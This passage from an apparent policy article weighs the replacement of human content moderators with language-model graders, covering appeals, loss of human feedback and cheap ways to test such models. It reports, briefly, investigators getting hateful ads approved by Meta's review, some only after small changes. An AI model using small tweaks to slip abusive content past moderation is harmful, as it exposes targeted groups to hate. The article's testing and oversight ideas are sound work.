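The effect on appeals could be just as serious. If 1,000 users appeal wrongful removals and a human reviewer errs in 10% of cases, independently of the first decision, about 900 will get their posts back. If the model that removed the posts reviews the appeals with the same instructions, it may repeat nearly all of its original decisions. Meta says people will handle appeals against disabled accounts, but it hasn't promised this for every removed post. A second review protects users only if the reviewer, perhaps a person or a model with different weaknesses, can reach a different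 answer.

Replacing moderators with models also removes people who might report a bad rule. Many questions from vendors never reached a policy writer, but those from Cognizant led Facebook to define a "premature" death. Without that definition, a model would have applied one interpretation of the word to every joke about John McCain, unless it had instructions to pass uncertain cases to a person.

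When fewer people review posts, platforms also get fewer new human decisions with which to train and check their models. Meta trained its models on reviewers' past decisions, and its claim of 13% fewer mistakes depends on a comparison with human performance. The company could keep a small, well-paid group of reviewers to supply new decisions and give them more time for each post than vendors' moderators had.

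### The case for cheap tests

The best reply to these objections is that platforms can test model graders cheaply, as developers test chatbots. Running a commercial model over all 4,000 posts in the Bluesky study cost between $17 and $63, depending on the model and the amount of policy in the prompt, so a test of 200 posts would cost about $1 to $3. A platform could repeat the test after every change to a rule or a model and see which decisions had changed.

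The policy team could also vary one detail of a post at a time. For a post that says "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men", the team could delete the first half and check whether the model's decision changes. This is more reliable than asking the model to explain its decision, since the rule it cites may not be what produced the answer. Running two different models and reviewing the posts they classify differently would help policy writers find unclear wording without a moderator having to risk a bad accuracy score to raise the question.

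If Facebook had tested posts about Öcalan's imprisonment each time it changed its review system, it could have found the missing exception in an afternoon. But somebody would have had to remember the exception and include it in the test. To find failures nobody has thought of, a platform still needs random samples, appeals and reports from people who know the country.

Those people also have to supply the right answers, since a test in Amharic needs judges who understand Amharic. Their work would be much more useful than it is now, because the platform could reuse their answers in every later test. Yet the union letter that Israel quotes about TikTok's Dublin cuts also lists experts in local languages and markets among the workers whose jobs were at risk. Cutting these jobs saves a platform money, but it also removes expertise that cheap models make more valuable.

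Outsiders can run tests too, though with more difficulty. In 2024 investigators submitted 22 advertisements in English and four Indian languages that insulted Muslims and called for their elimination. Meta approved 14 of them, and three more after small changes, according to APC. Meta could let researchers submit such examples directly to its graders, without placing advertisements that might reach the public. The Oversight Board's co-chairs have offered to assess the new systems independently.
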